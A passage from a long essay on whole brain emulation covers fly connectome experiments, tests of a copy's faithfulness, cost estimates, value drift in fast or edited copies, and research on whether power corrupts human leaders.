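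In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected the body of a virtual fly to a network based on the 302 neurons of a worm. They then trained the layers between the network and the body, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking, and the fly's ability to walk must have come mostly from the trained layers. One of the paper's reviewers asked for a test of whether a shuffled or random network would have done just as well.

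Minnick and colleagues ran that check on their fly. Without any training, they compared the real wiring with a shuffled version in which each neuron had the same number of connections, but to different neurons. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls. They reached 95 percent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 percent with the shuffled wiring.

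This is good evidence that a wiring map contains information about behaviour, though less than the score suggests. The researchers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards a smell, and the network mainly supplied one number, for how much the fly likes the smell. When they removed the network's smell-memory centre and set that number by hand, the fly again found every source in a simpler arena. They also tested 15 pathways whose function in living flies is known, and seven passed without changes to the map. Most of the others gave no response, responded only with something added, or acted in the wrong direction.

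### A good navigator with a bad memory

Minnick and colleagues got the most useful result for judging a human copy when they let the model fly learn. In a living fly, 5 to 10 percent of the cells that store smell memories respond to a given odour, so the fly can learn to associate a punishment with that odour alone. In the model, about 68 percent of these cells fired for any odour, and once started, they kept firing even with no odour present.

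The researchers then trained flies with a signal that stands for punishment. Before training, all 20 flies went to the odour. After training in which the signal came with the odour, none did, which looked like ordinary learning. But all 20 also avoided the odour after training with the signal alone, even though the odour had never accompanied the punishment. When the researchers reduced the output of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength, this fault disappeared. Flies then avoided the odour if it had accompanied the punishment and still approached it if it had not.

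The network with the faulty memory had found 95 percent of the odour sources, so an examiner who watched it navigate would have passed it. A woman's copy with a comparable fault might greet her friends by name and do her old job well, then distrust everyone after one colleague betrayed it. It would also give sensible reasons for each suspicion. This is only an analogy, but it shows why examiners would need to test how a copy learns as well as what it knows.

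People can also remain coherent while their emotions or judgement change. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events. A patient on a sedative such as Valium may hold a sensible conversation and not remember it the next day. After a sleepless night, people can often manage familiar work, but they are more irritable and form new memories less well. Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can leave intelligence almost intact but make a person reckless or indifferent to others.

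Drugs and lost sleep can change a person's character while leaving the brain's wiring nearly unchanged. If modellers got the chemistry of learning slightly wrong, the copy might resemble someone on a drug that never wears off. Such cases support Bostrom's suggestion that preserving a person's values may take a more exact copy than preserving useful skills.

A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* was hopeful about imperfect uploads because artificial networks keep working after engineers prune them or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to run in noisier conditions. Another replied that such damage consists mostly of small, unrelated errors, which tend to cancel out, while an error that affects the whole brain in the same way does not. The second commenter gave the example of LSD, which transforms a person's experience even though perhaps a millionth of a gram, or about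 ten molecules per synapse, reaches the brain.

The difference grows with time if the error lies in a learning rule. Suppose each lesson leaves behind a random error of typical size s and a consistent bias of size b. If nothing corrects them, then after n lessons

accumulated random error ≈ s × √n, accumulated bias = b × n

The bias exceeds the random error after more than (s ÷ b)² lessons. If it starts out a hundred times smaller, that takes 10,000 lessons, or 100 days at a hundred lessons a day. Living brains have ways of keeping their activity in balance, and a copy that included them might correct some of the bias. Without them, a copy could pass every test in its first week and still become a different person within months.

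The fly results give some support to both commenters. The fly still reached 2.5 of 3 sources on average after Minnick and colleagues removed 20 percent of its neurons at random. When they instead removed the 1 percent with the most synapses, it reached none, mainly because its legs barely moved.

The hopeful commenter gave a good answer to the LSD example. The drug affects even a few neurons in a dish, so modellers could easily find that sort of error by comparing simulated neurons with real ones. This should work for faults that show within minutes. It would help much less with errors in a rule that governs how memories settle over weeks, because neurons in a dish don't have a person's experiences to store.

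### Checking a copy against someone who is gone

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard tests of whether an emulation is faithful. They want tests that use simulated bodies and deliberate interventions, rather than only checking whether an emulation predicts brain activity. Their report does not cover whether personality is preserved. Testing a copy of a person is also difficult because the original is no longer there to answer the same questions for comparison.

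Examiners could collect the original's answers in advance. Over several years they might record a volunteer's decisions on hundreds of dilemmas, lock some of the answers away, and later give the same dilemmas to her copy. They should not expect perfect agreement, because she would not always agree with herself. A fairer measure is

relative agreement = (how often the copy matches her) ÷ (how often she matches herself on another day)

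If a person repeats her own answers 85 percent of the time and the copy matches them 80 percent of the time, the copy scores 0.94 (80 divided by 85). That average can hide a serious change, because the missing 6 percent might be spread evenly over every subject or consist almost entirely of cases in which she had shown mercy and the copy did not.

A language model trained on her interviews might also score well on such a test. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its makers could have known that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. With a person, examiners could compare the copy's internal activity with recordings from her living brain, but these would cover only a tiny fraction of her neurons.

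Asking the copy would not establish whether it had kept the person's character. A copy of a patient person would remember being patient and sincerely believe that it still was, even if it had changed. Friends and family might judge better, since they often notice when an illness or a new medicine has changed someone. But they would know the person mostly from ordinary life, so they might miss a change that appeared only when nobody could contradict the copy.

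A better approach is to test the copying method on animals before using it on anyone. Experimenters could teach one mouse to fear a tone and another to fear a light, scan both, and see whether each copy had the right fear. They could also test for individual character. Even fruit flies have habits that distinguish one from another. Suppose researchers record the habits of ten flies, copy all ten, and ask examiners to match the copies to the records. The chance of getting every match right by luck is

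1 ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) = 1 in 3,628,800

No one can run this test yet. Researchers have judged the fly models by how flies in general behave, not by the habits of the particular fly whose brain was mapped. Janelia and its partners have come closer with the zebrafish, because researchers could compare a model built from one fish's brain map with recordings of the same fish's behaviour and brain activity.

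If a method passed such tests in flies, fish, mice and monkeys, people would have real grounds for trusting it with a human. They would still be extrapolating about what matters most, because no animal experiment can show whether a copy would keep a promise or respect a court's rulings. Scanning many people would help, because a fault in the method should change many of the copies in the same way, and their families could compare the changes they noticed. This check would not be available for the first person copied.

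### What it would cost, and when it might happen

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, but estimates of the cost have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of checking a complete map by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion, plus $200 million to $300 million for the images. Schons, writing in Asimov Press in 2026, thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human checking about eightyfold.

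The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Checking alone now costs roughly $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and at that rate a human map would cost $86 trillion. If the cost fell eightyfold, the map would still cost about $1 trillion. For the whole map to cost about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

Schons's dates assume that each stage succeeds before the next begins. He expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, given about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the 2090s. His simple extrapolation from today's prices gives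 about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, so the estimate of tens of billions assumes that prices keep falling. The human estimates are for a generic emulation. A copy faithful to one person would come later, and he does not try to date it.

Running a copy would take a large data centre. Schons estimates that even simple model neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory at human scale. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, holds 80 gigabytes:

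1 to 3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 12,500 to 37,500 chips

His round figure is 20,000 chips. Simulating neurons more realistically and including working plasticity would raise the number, while leaving out the weakest synapses would lower it, so 10,000 to 40,000 is a reasonable range for one emulation. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a copy that uses 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. A government that wanted ten thousand copied police officers would need 200 million chips.

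The time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another limits speed more than calculation does. This is why the Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a living brain, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up would be far harder, because a signal that takes a millisecond to pass between two neurons would have to arrive in a microsecond, about as long as a single message takes on today's fastest computer networks.

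AI could bring the dates forward, though the physical work on tissue would still limit the pace. Money and people could matter as much, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons doubts that gains in single steps will multiply across the whole pipeline, because its dozens of stages depend on one another.

The final check would also be hard to shorten with AI. If a copy runs at human speed, examiners need ten years to find out whether a patient woman's copy is still patient after ten years. At five times human speed, they need two years. They could learn much more about the first year by running a thousand copies at once, but they would not reach the tenth year any sooner.

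## What speed, copying and editing would do to a copy's values

Suppose engineers copy a woman's mind perfectly. The copy starts out wanting what she wants, but its values may drift because of a very long life, strange living conditions, editing, or competition among copies.

### A thousand years in one year

At 1,000 times human speed, the copy lives through a subjective year in less than nine hours. The 75 years between a person's fifteenth and ninetieth birthdays take about 27 days.

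Psychologists measure personality change in two main ways. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to one another, for example whether the most patient teenagers become some of the most patient pensioners. It is a correlation, usually between 0 (no relation) and 1 (the same order). Mean-level change is how far the group's average score moves, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ.

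*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of rank-order results from 178,503 people, found that stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. An earlier review by Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, found that stability was still rising in middle age, from 0.64 at 30 to about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* reports strong evidence from Australia that stability falls after 50, but more mixed results from Germany. Anyone looking for a volunteer with a stable personality therefore has little reason to prefer a 60-year-old to a 30-year-old.

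Few studies follow the same people for very long. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (2019), Damian, Spengler and colleagues compared 1,795 Americans' personalities in adolescence and 50 years later. The rank-order correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error, and traits had changed by half a standard deviation on average, mostly towards greater maturity. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues found no significant correlation between teachers' ratings of pupils and ratings of the same people 63 years later. But that study had only 174 participants, used a single question for each characteristic, and relied on different raters at the two ages. Both studies also began with teenagers, whose personalities would probably change more than those of a 40-year-old volunteer.

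Personality traits are only a rough guide to values, which matter more for trust. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The average correlation between the importance people gave a value at the start and at the end was 0.44. Even between surveys one to three years apart it was only 0.53, so much of the instability was probably measurement error or passing mood. The importance people gave to power was the least stable, with a correlation of 0.38 over the 12 years, though this was already down to 0.45 after one year.

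In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues tracked Germans over periods of 18 and 26 years and found that their values kept changing until about age 40. Concern for others and for social order grew, while concern for success and power shrank. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only these two projects as taking a true lifespan approach to adult values.

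### Why a lifetime does not predict a millennium

The average change of half a standard deviation in 50 years is compatible with very different futures. A thousand years contains 20 such periods. If a person's character changes by that amount in the first one, the total could be:

- steady trend: 0.5 × 20 = 10 standard deviations
- independent random steps: 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations
- pull back towards a set point: still about 0.5 standard deviations

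A shift of 10 would put the copy far outside the human range. A shift of 2.2 could move a woman of average patience to a level found in only about one person in a hundred. If her set point were strong, her friends might still recognise her.

The evidence suggests that personality changes partly add up over time, with some pull back toward a set point. Damian and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which traits changed by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation per decade. If those changes all added up, some traits would move by a full standard deviation in 50 years. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. Average conscientiousness was 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15, but its rises and falls along the way totalled 1.91, so much of the change had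 reversed.

Those reversals may depend on how a human life usually goes. Leijen and colleagues list three possible sources of value change in adults: upheavals in society, life events such as parenthood and retirement, and physical decline. An emulation would not decline physically, and it might never raise a child or retire. People's usual movement towards maturity might therefore stop or reverse in a copy.

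Evidence from humans is much more useful at low speeds. If early emulations run at no more than five times human speed, an emulation would experience at most five years during a year in office, well within the time spans psychologists have measured.

### Isolation, a simulated body and other copies

A fast copy would have trouble socializing with ordinary people, as AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* points out. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour meeting with a biological minister would last almost six weeks for the copy. It could slow down for the meeting, but it would lose its speed advantage while it did. If it stayed fast, its friends, critics and rivals would all have to be other fast emulations.

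The nearest human evidence comes from crews sealed in chambers to simulate a flight to Mars. Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, repeatedly questioned six people during 105 days of confinement. The crew's values did not significantly converge, and if anything moved apart. In the last 35 days, when the crew had more autonomy, members blamed more of their tension on differences over pleasure, kindness and tradition.

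This is some evidence, though very little, against the idea that a small, isolated group must come to think alike. A later paper by Sandal, Smith and colleagues, *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, covered 24 people, made up of 12 cosmonauts and two simulation crews of six. The longer simulation lasted 520 days, and its six men reacted to confinement very differently. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 520 days in twelve and a half hours. The crews also had their own bodies and knew when their confinement would end.

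A simulated body could also change a copy's values. Hunger, tiredness, pain and hormones affect what people want from hour to hour, and engineers would have to choose settings for all of them. They might switch off fatigue to get more work done. After a subjective century without tiredness or illness, a copy might find it hard to sympathise with people who need rest. Nobody has evidence either way, because no human has lived like that.

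Copying can also cause conflict before any values have drifted. Many human wishes are indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. If a man who wants to be president is copied, the two will have identical values, but each will want the office for himself and only one can hold it. A mother's copy may long to be with her children while the original is already with them. Wyeth thinks an emulation can often transfer such wishes to its new situation, but that this may fail in people whose values are strongly indexical.

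He also expects an emulation to drift from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The original would change too, so the emulation would have to keep studying her to go on serving her faithfully. He suspects that near-perfect loyalty would usually decay into the weaker kind, in which the copy still cares somewhat about the original but no longer acts as her agent.

### Breeding a cleverer copy

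Editing might change values faster than experience does. A team that did not understand how brains produce intelligence could still try to breed smarter copies by randomly changing a thousand of them, keeping the one that scored best on a test, and starting the next round from that one.

The test measures only intelligence. If the changes that raise the score also tend to weaken sympathy, then sympathy will fall even though nobody intended it. Animal breeders see the same effect when selection for one trait brings another along with it. In each round,

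expected shift in sympathy = correlation with the test score × the winner's lead on the test

The best of 1,000 random variants will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above their average. If the correlation between sympathy and the score is only −0.1, the winner's sympathy will be about 0.3 standard deviations below average, which an examiner could easily miss. After ten rounds the expected loss is more than 3 standard deviations, if each round produces as much variation as the last. These standard deviations measure the spread among the variants, so if the edits were slight, the loss would be smaller relative to the differences between people.

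The improved copy might eventually understand itself well enough to go on improving without further drift, but its values could already have changed by then. Long pauses between rounds would give each new version time to look for unwanted changes and correct the method. The team could also stop after a modest gain and have the cleverer copies work on safe AI instead. Either plan requires restraint from everyone who can run such a search, since a rival who skips the pauses will finish sooner. That is an argument for strict regulation or a monopoly, both of which put more power in fewer hands.

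The people willing to try this might also be the wrong people to do it. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so the search would create many psychologically damaged copies, and anyone horrified by that would refuse to take part. Early scanning would also kill the original, which favours volunteers who tolerate risk. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died might reduce that bias, but the most squeamish copies could still leave the search to the least squeamish.

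Emulations have one advantage over biological humans in policing such a search. Testing a mind takes time because the mind has to attempt hard problems. If each variant needs a subjective month of testing, other emulations running at the same speed have a subjective month to notice the search. A search over many rounds could therefore seem sudden to biological humans but slow to those emulations.

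### When the hardest workers multiply

A population's values can change even if every copy keeps its own. Suppose some copies do nothing but work, while others spend a tenth of their time on friends, music and voting. The full-time workers earn more, buy more hardware and make more copies of themselves. Let their numbers double every month, and let the others grow at nine tenths of that rate. Then

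ratio after t months = starting ratio × 2^(0.1 × t)

If the full-time workers start as 1 percent of the population, they reach 99 percent after about 133 months, or 11 years. A shortage of hardware would limit the total number of copies, but the shares could still change in the same way. Testing individual copies for drift would not detect this shift, because no copy's own values have changed.

Bostrom described this danger in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines uploads competing in a world where love, humour, art, play and parenthood no longer help anyone reproduce. The winners might be minds that do nothing but repetitive work. In another version, uploads gradually replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do each job better, until the economy is full of highly intelligent activity but contains nobody whose welfare matters. As a safeguard, Bostrom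 proposes a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to control the competition.

Bayesian Investor's *Ems Evolve* (2017) calls Bostrom's essay the most serious description of the concern and too cautious to disagree with easily, but does not share the fear. The post places the danger in the distant future and in a world without a powerful singleton. The arithmetic above shows that the change could come sooner if copying is fast and the hardest workers have a steady advantage. But the advantage might not be steady. If customers pay more for honest lawyers and patient nurses, honest and patient copies will multiply too. Competition would preserve the values that buyers can observe and will pay for, but would do much less to protect kindness towards people with no money.

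The emulated workers need not be unhappy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to assume that an emulation would hate constant work just because they themselves would. Whether emulations enjoy their work matters for their welfare, but their enjoyment would offer little reassurance to people who depend on them, because they could enjoy every hour of it and still not care what happens to biological humans.

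### Is drift a fault?

In the discussion of his proposal, Wyeth argued that value drift is not necessarily bad, because people usually endorse how their values change. He added that he still feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. A commenter replied that the later self does the judging and naturally prefers its current values. The commenter guessed that about 70 percent of the apparent endorsement comes from this circularity and another 20 percent from people justifying their past decisions, which leaves 10 percent for changes the earlier self would have accepted as improvements.

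A critic suggested that at four or five Wyeth would have wanted to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he had wanted to play with swords then and still does, and that minds become much more stable after childhood. His critics thought adults also change over decades and are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years. One could imagine a future self that would seem horrifying after hundreds of years of drift.

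Wright and colleagues give the critics some support. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. But long-running surveys showed that traits change about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more. The question was about people in general, but someone who underestimates how much others change may well underestimate their own change too.

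Even sincere approval at every step might not justify the result. If a copy keeps 99.9 percent of its commitments each year, and never returns to one it has dropped, then after 1,000 years it has

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent

of them left. If it keeps 99 percent each year, almost none remain. Each year's self could be quite content with the year before, while the woman who volunteered would have refused the whole journey.

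The copy's approval of its own changed values gives little assurance to the people under its authority. They accepted a woman whose record they had examined, and after 600 subjective years they might be dealing with somebody else. Yet the later copy could be right. A ruler copied in 1700 and kept from changing might still defend slavery. Wyeth does not believe in "correct" values, so in his view whether the copy has improved is only a matter of opinion, both for its different selves and for everyone else. Dai thinks there may be a fact of the matter, and objected to making a safety plan depend on a philosophical question that nobody is likely to settle in time. Wyeth replied that his plan does not need an answer, because it would be enough for some emulations to work out what they really value.

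Unlike with a human, people could restart a version of the copy saved before its values changed, show it what the later copy had done, and ask whether it approved. The earlier copy might reject a real improvement because it had not had the experiences that justified it. It would also have a stake in the answer, since a verdict against the later copy might put the earlier one back in power.

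## What research shows about power and behaviour

Power could change a copy's conduct in the first week, even though its values might take years to drift. People who expect this usually quote the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote this on 5 April 1887, during an argument about how historians should judge popes and kings.

Acton had reviewed a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton. Creighton edited the journal that published the review, as First Things' *Power and corruption* explains, but he complained about it privately. Acton's reply is the first letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887). He could not understand how Creighton could call the later medieval popes tolerant when they had built up the Inquisition. He accused Creighton of presuming that popes and kings had done no wrong. He argued that any presumption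 should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, because the law seldom held them responsible and historians therefore had to.

The famous sentence was therefore part of a rule about the burden of proof. Acton gave examples, such as Elizabeth I, who had reportedly asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. But he did not compare rulers with similar people who never ruled. In his notes on writing history, he also advised basing the final judgment of a person on their worst action. A king can do far more harm than a baker, so by that standard the king will usually look worse even if their characters are the same.

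### Simulated managers

To learn what power does, researchers need to compare similar people with and without it. The psychologist David Kipnis tried this in 1972 with 28 business students, who each managed workers in a simulated company. Half could change the workers' pay or transfer them, while the rest could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker, or 16 percent. The other managers always used persuasion because they had no other option, so this difference is weak evidence about character.

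Managers with powers rated their workers lower and more often thought the workers were motivated by outside rewards such as pay. Only five of the 14 managers with powers wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 11 of the 14 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20. Still, it is plausible that a manager who has just raised someone's pay would easily conclude that the person works only for money. Similarly, an emulation that could pay, pause or delete everyone around it might never find out who would have helped it willingly.

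MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's findings and asked nine specialists, but found none. His own attempt had only seven managers, and three of them openly doubted that their workers, whom he had invented, were real. He concluded that managers had become reluctant to use their powers, but he had counted only threats, and all four managers who could offer raises did so. Kipnis's findings therefore remain largely untested.

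The best-known experiment on power is even harder to interpret. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned fourteen. He concluded that power makes ordinary people cruel. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* reports the journalist Maria Konnikova's view that the real lesson is about institutions and the expectations people bring to them. The article adds that a small group of young men cannot represent the range of human personality. The guards received power and a familiar role at the same time, so nobody can tell which made them cruel.

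### A game with real money

Later researchers avoided giving people a role to act out. In *Interpersonal Power* (2015), Sturm and Antonakis define power as the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. By this definition, a leader can gain power by controlling more people or by having more choice about what to do to them. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied both the number of people a leader controlled and how much choice the leader had.

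The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with one or three followers, who could do nothing about it. By default, the leader received slightly more than each follower. A generous option evened out the payments. An antisocial option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers in total.

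Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 149 leaders at a European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table compares how often leaders chose either antisocial option. The first set of figures comes from Bendahan and colleagues' statistical model, and the second from a simple count of choices in the later experiment.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
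|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

More choice led to more antisocial decisions in both experiments. In the later one, the share of leaders who made them rose from 25 to 51 percent. Having more followers made a clear difference only in the first experiment. Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with more followers gave less weight to principles when they reasoned about unrelated moral dilemmas, but this reasoning was only weakly linked to the leaders' payments.

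The effect of extra choice is also somewhat fragile. Giurge and colleagues excluded from their analysis 14 leaders who had taken part in very small sessions, where people could more easily guess who was paired with whom. When they included those leaders, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify the people they would hurt.

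These results do not reveal whether power changed the leaders or only tempted them. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with this formula:

satisfaction = L + l × x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In this model, a leader starts with some money and chooses how far to tilt its division, gaining from each unit of tilt. A social norm allows a certain amount of tilt. Each unit beyond that causes the leader some discomfort, which the researchers expect to shrink as the leader's power grows. The leader breaks the norm if the gain from each unit is greater than the discomfort, so on this account power corrupts by reducing the discomfort.

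But suppose that breaking the norm at all also carries a fixed discomfort, K. The leader then breaks it only if

(l − c) × (x − n) > K

A larger prize (a larger x) will now tempt more people even if nobody's conscience has changed. The fourth option paid three times as much extra as the third, so the gain may have outweighed the guilt. Having more followers could have a similar effect, because the same antisocial choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, which may have felt less cruel.

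### Leaders who broke their own rule

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether leaders would keep to a standard they had set. Before anyone had a role, the participants said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3 percent picked the antisocial one, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. In the second stage, 72 of them, chosen at random, received two more followers, and in the third they also received the most lucrative option. The others kept one follower and three options throughout.

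Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand, 44 of the 94 with less power (47 percent) never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power (19 percent). Many leaders therefore broke their own rule even with little power, but a much larger share did so when they had slightly more.

Time alone did not make the leaders more antisocial. In the group whose power stayed the same, the estimated chance of choosing antisocially in all five rounds of a stage was 14, 13 and 15 percent across the three stages. In the other group it rose from 20 to 25 to 39 percent, with most of the increase coming after the new option appeared. This is mildly reassuring about a copy that holds a small, fixed amount of authority for a long time, although the whole game lasted only one session.

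The researchers had also measured the leaders' personalities several weeks earlier. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty slowed the decline in their behaviour as their power grew. An honest leader would still tend to end up behaving better than a dishonest one with the same power, because she behaved better at the start.

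In a single experiment, antisocial choices increased most among powerful leaders with high testosterone. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, the engineers who set the hormone levels in an emulation's simulated body would also influence how it handled power, perhaps without realising it.

### Power as a loosened brake

In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) offer a general theory of how power affects behaviour. Powerful people have more freedom and more rewards within reach, so they pay attention to what they might gain and act on their impulses. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they hold back. On this theory, power's effect depends on the person's existing inclinations, because it makes them freer to act on them. A generous official may give more freely, while a vain one may demand more praise.

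DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment, and found that the link between power and selfishness depended on moral identity, which is how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, as feeling powerful made the first group less alert to the moral side of a decision and the second group more alert to it.

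Other experiments have had similar results. MacLellan describes one by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), who asked students to divide work between themselves and absent people. Students who associated power with responsibility took on more of the work, while those who saw relationships as exchanges left more of it to the others. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that power increased people's sense of entitlement and willingness to exploit others, and that the danger is greatest in those who most want power.

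Selectors could look for a strong moral identity in a volunteer, but the honesty result is a reason for caution about relying on it to protect against the effects of power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the two findings could both be correct. But DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues let leaders take money from other people in the experiment. The second situation is closer to what a copy in office would face, and in it honest people behaved better at first but were still corrupted by power.

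### Why the priming studies deserve little weight

Many experiments on power ask participants to write for a few minutes about a time when they had power over someone, rather than giving them actual power. This technique, called priming, is meant to put them in a powerful frame of mind. Giurge and colleagues point out that the task may reveal what the experiment is about, and participants may then behave as they think powerful people should.

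Some of these effects have also failed to replicate. One team reported that recalling power in a writing task made people better at golf and darts. Calin-Jageman and co-workers repeated the golf experiment twice and added three related tests, with 603 participants in total. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.22. If 0.09 is right, a random person who has recalled power will outperform one who has not about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Although golf skill has little to do with corruption, studies that used the same writing task to investigate greed or cruelty are also in doubt if the task barely affects people.

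Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method. They found that its effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily people could recall a memory of power. Replications might therefore fail when participants struggle to do so.

This could be true, but the history of a related method is discouraging. Psychologists once reported that words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), researchers who failed to reproduce the effect often published their results as discoveries about when it occurs. Taken together, the 15 tests done by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large positive one. Independent teams then ran tests with plans registered in advance and mostly found no effect. Supporters of power priming could avoid repeating this history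 by predicting, before a replication starts, which participants will show the effect.

### What happens to politicians' money

Field researchers cannot assign political offices at random, but close elections come near to doing so. A candidate who wins by a few votes probably resembles one who loses by a few, so if their fortunes later diverge, holding office is the likely cause.

Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used this method to study Indian state politicians, who must declare their assets whenever they stand for election. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster than those of runners-up, and the gap held in close elections. Over a five-year term, it compounds to between

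1.03^5 ≈ 1.16 and 1.05^5 ≈ 1.28

so a winner would end up 16 to 28 percent richer than a similar loser. The gap was larger in more corrupt states and for ministers, who have more power than ordinary members. The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), an Indian group that works with these declarations, reports that Rikhil Bhavnani separately found a gap of 4 to 6 percent. Both results depend on politicians declaring their wealth truthfully, and those with the most to hide have the most reason not to.

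*The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) examined more than 10,000 mayoral elections in Brazil. On average, both mayors and runners-up grew richer by 11 to 12 percent a year, with no reliable difference. But in towns with weak institutions, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than runners-up's wealth. Where oversight was strong, mayors gained no more than runners-up, or gained less. The mayors in the two kinds of town had similar backgrounds, so the difference probably came more from their circumstances than from the sort of person who won.

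People can also gain from holding offices with hardly any formal power. *The Private Returns to Public Service* (Imami, Mendola and Uberti, 2026) studied Albanian town councillors, who receive only token pay and have no formal say over public hiring or contracts. Nineteen months after the 2019 elections, winning a seat had raised a candidate's chance of having a job by about 9 percentage points and substantially increased earnings. The researchers attribute this mainly to political connections. The councillors may not have asked for anything, since employers have their own reasons to do favours for people in office. A powerful emulation would attract such offers too, even if the original had wanted little.

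Politicians can get richer in office without behaving badly. In Britain, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) found that serving in Parliament nearly doubled the wealth of Conservative members but had no clear effect on the wealth of Labour members. Well-paid company directorships, which are legal, seem to account for much of the Conservatives' gain. Dahlgaard, Kjøller and Kristensen (2025), in *Reward or punishment?*, argue that some officeholders probably lose money by serving, even where officeholders gain on average.

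Research on public contracts comes closer to measuring misconduct. Lehne and colleagues (2017) found evidence that Indian politicians intervened in the award of rural road contracts. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) found that Brazilian firms connected to the winner of a close mayoral race became more likely to receive public contracts. In both countries, politicians appear to have used public money to help their associates.

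Evidence is mixed on whether politicians profit more the longer they stay in office, as they might if power steadily wore down character. *Dynamic Returns to Political Tenure* (Machielsen, 2026) found that members of the Dutch lower house between 1848 and 1917 made their financial gains in their first two terms, with no substantial gains later. An early draft of the Indian research, however, found large gains for incumbents and none for newcomers. Those incumbents may have had weaker scruples by then, or they may have learned how to profit from office.

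### How far the evidence reaches

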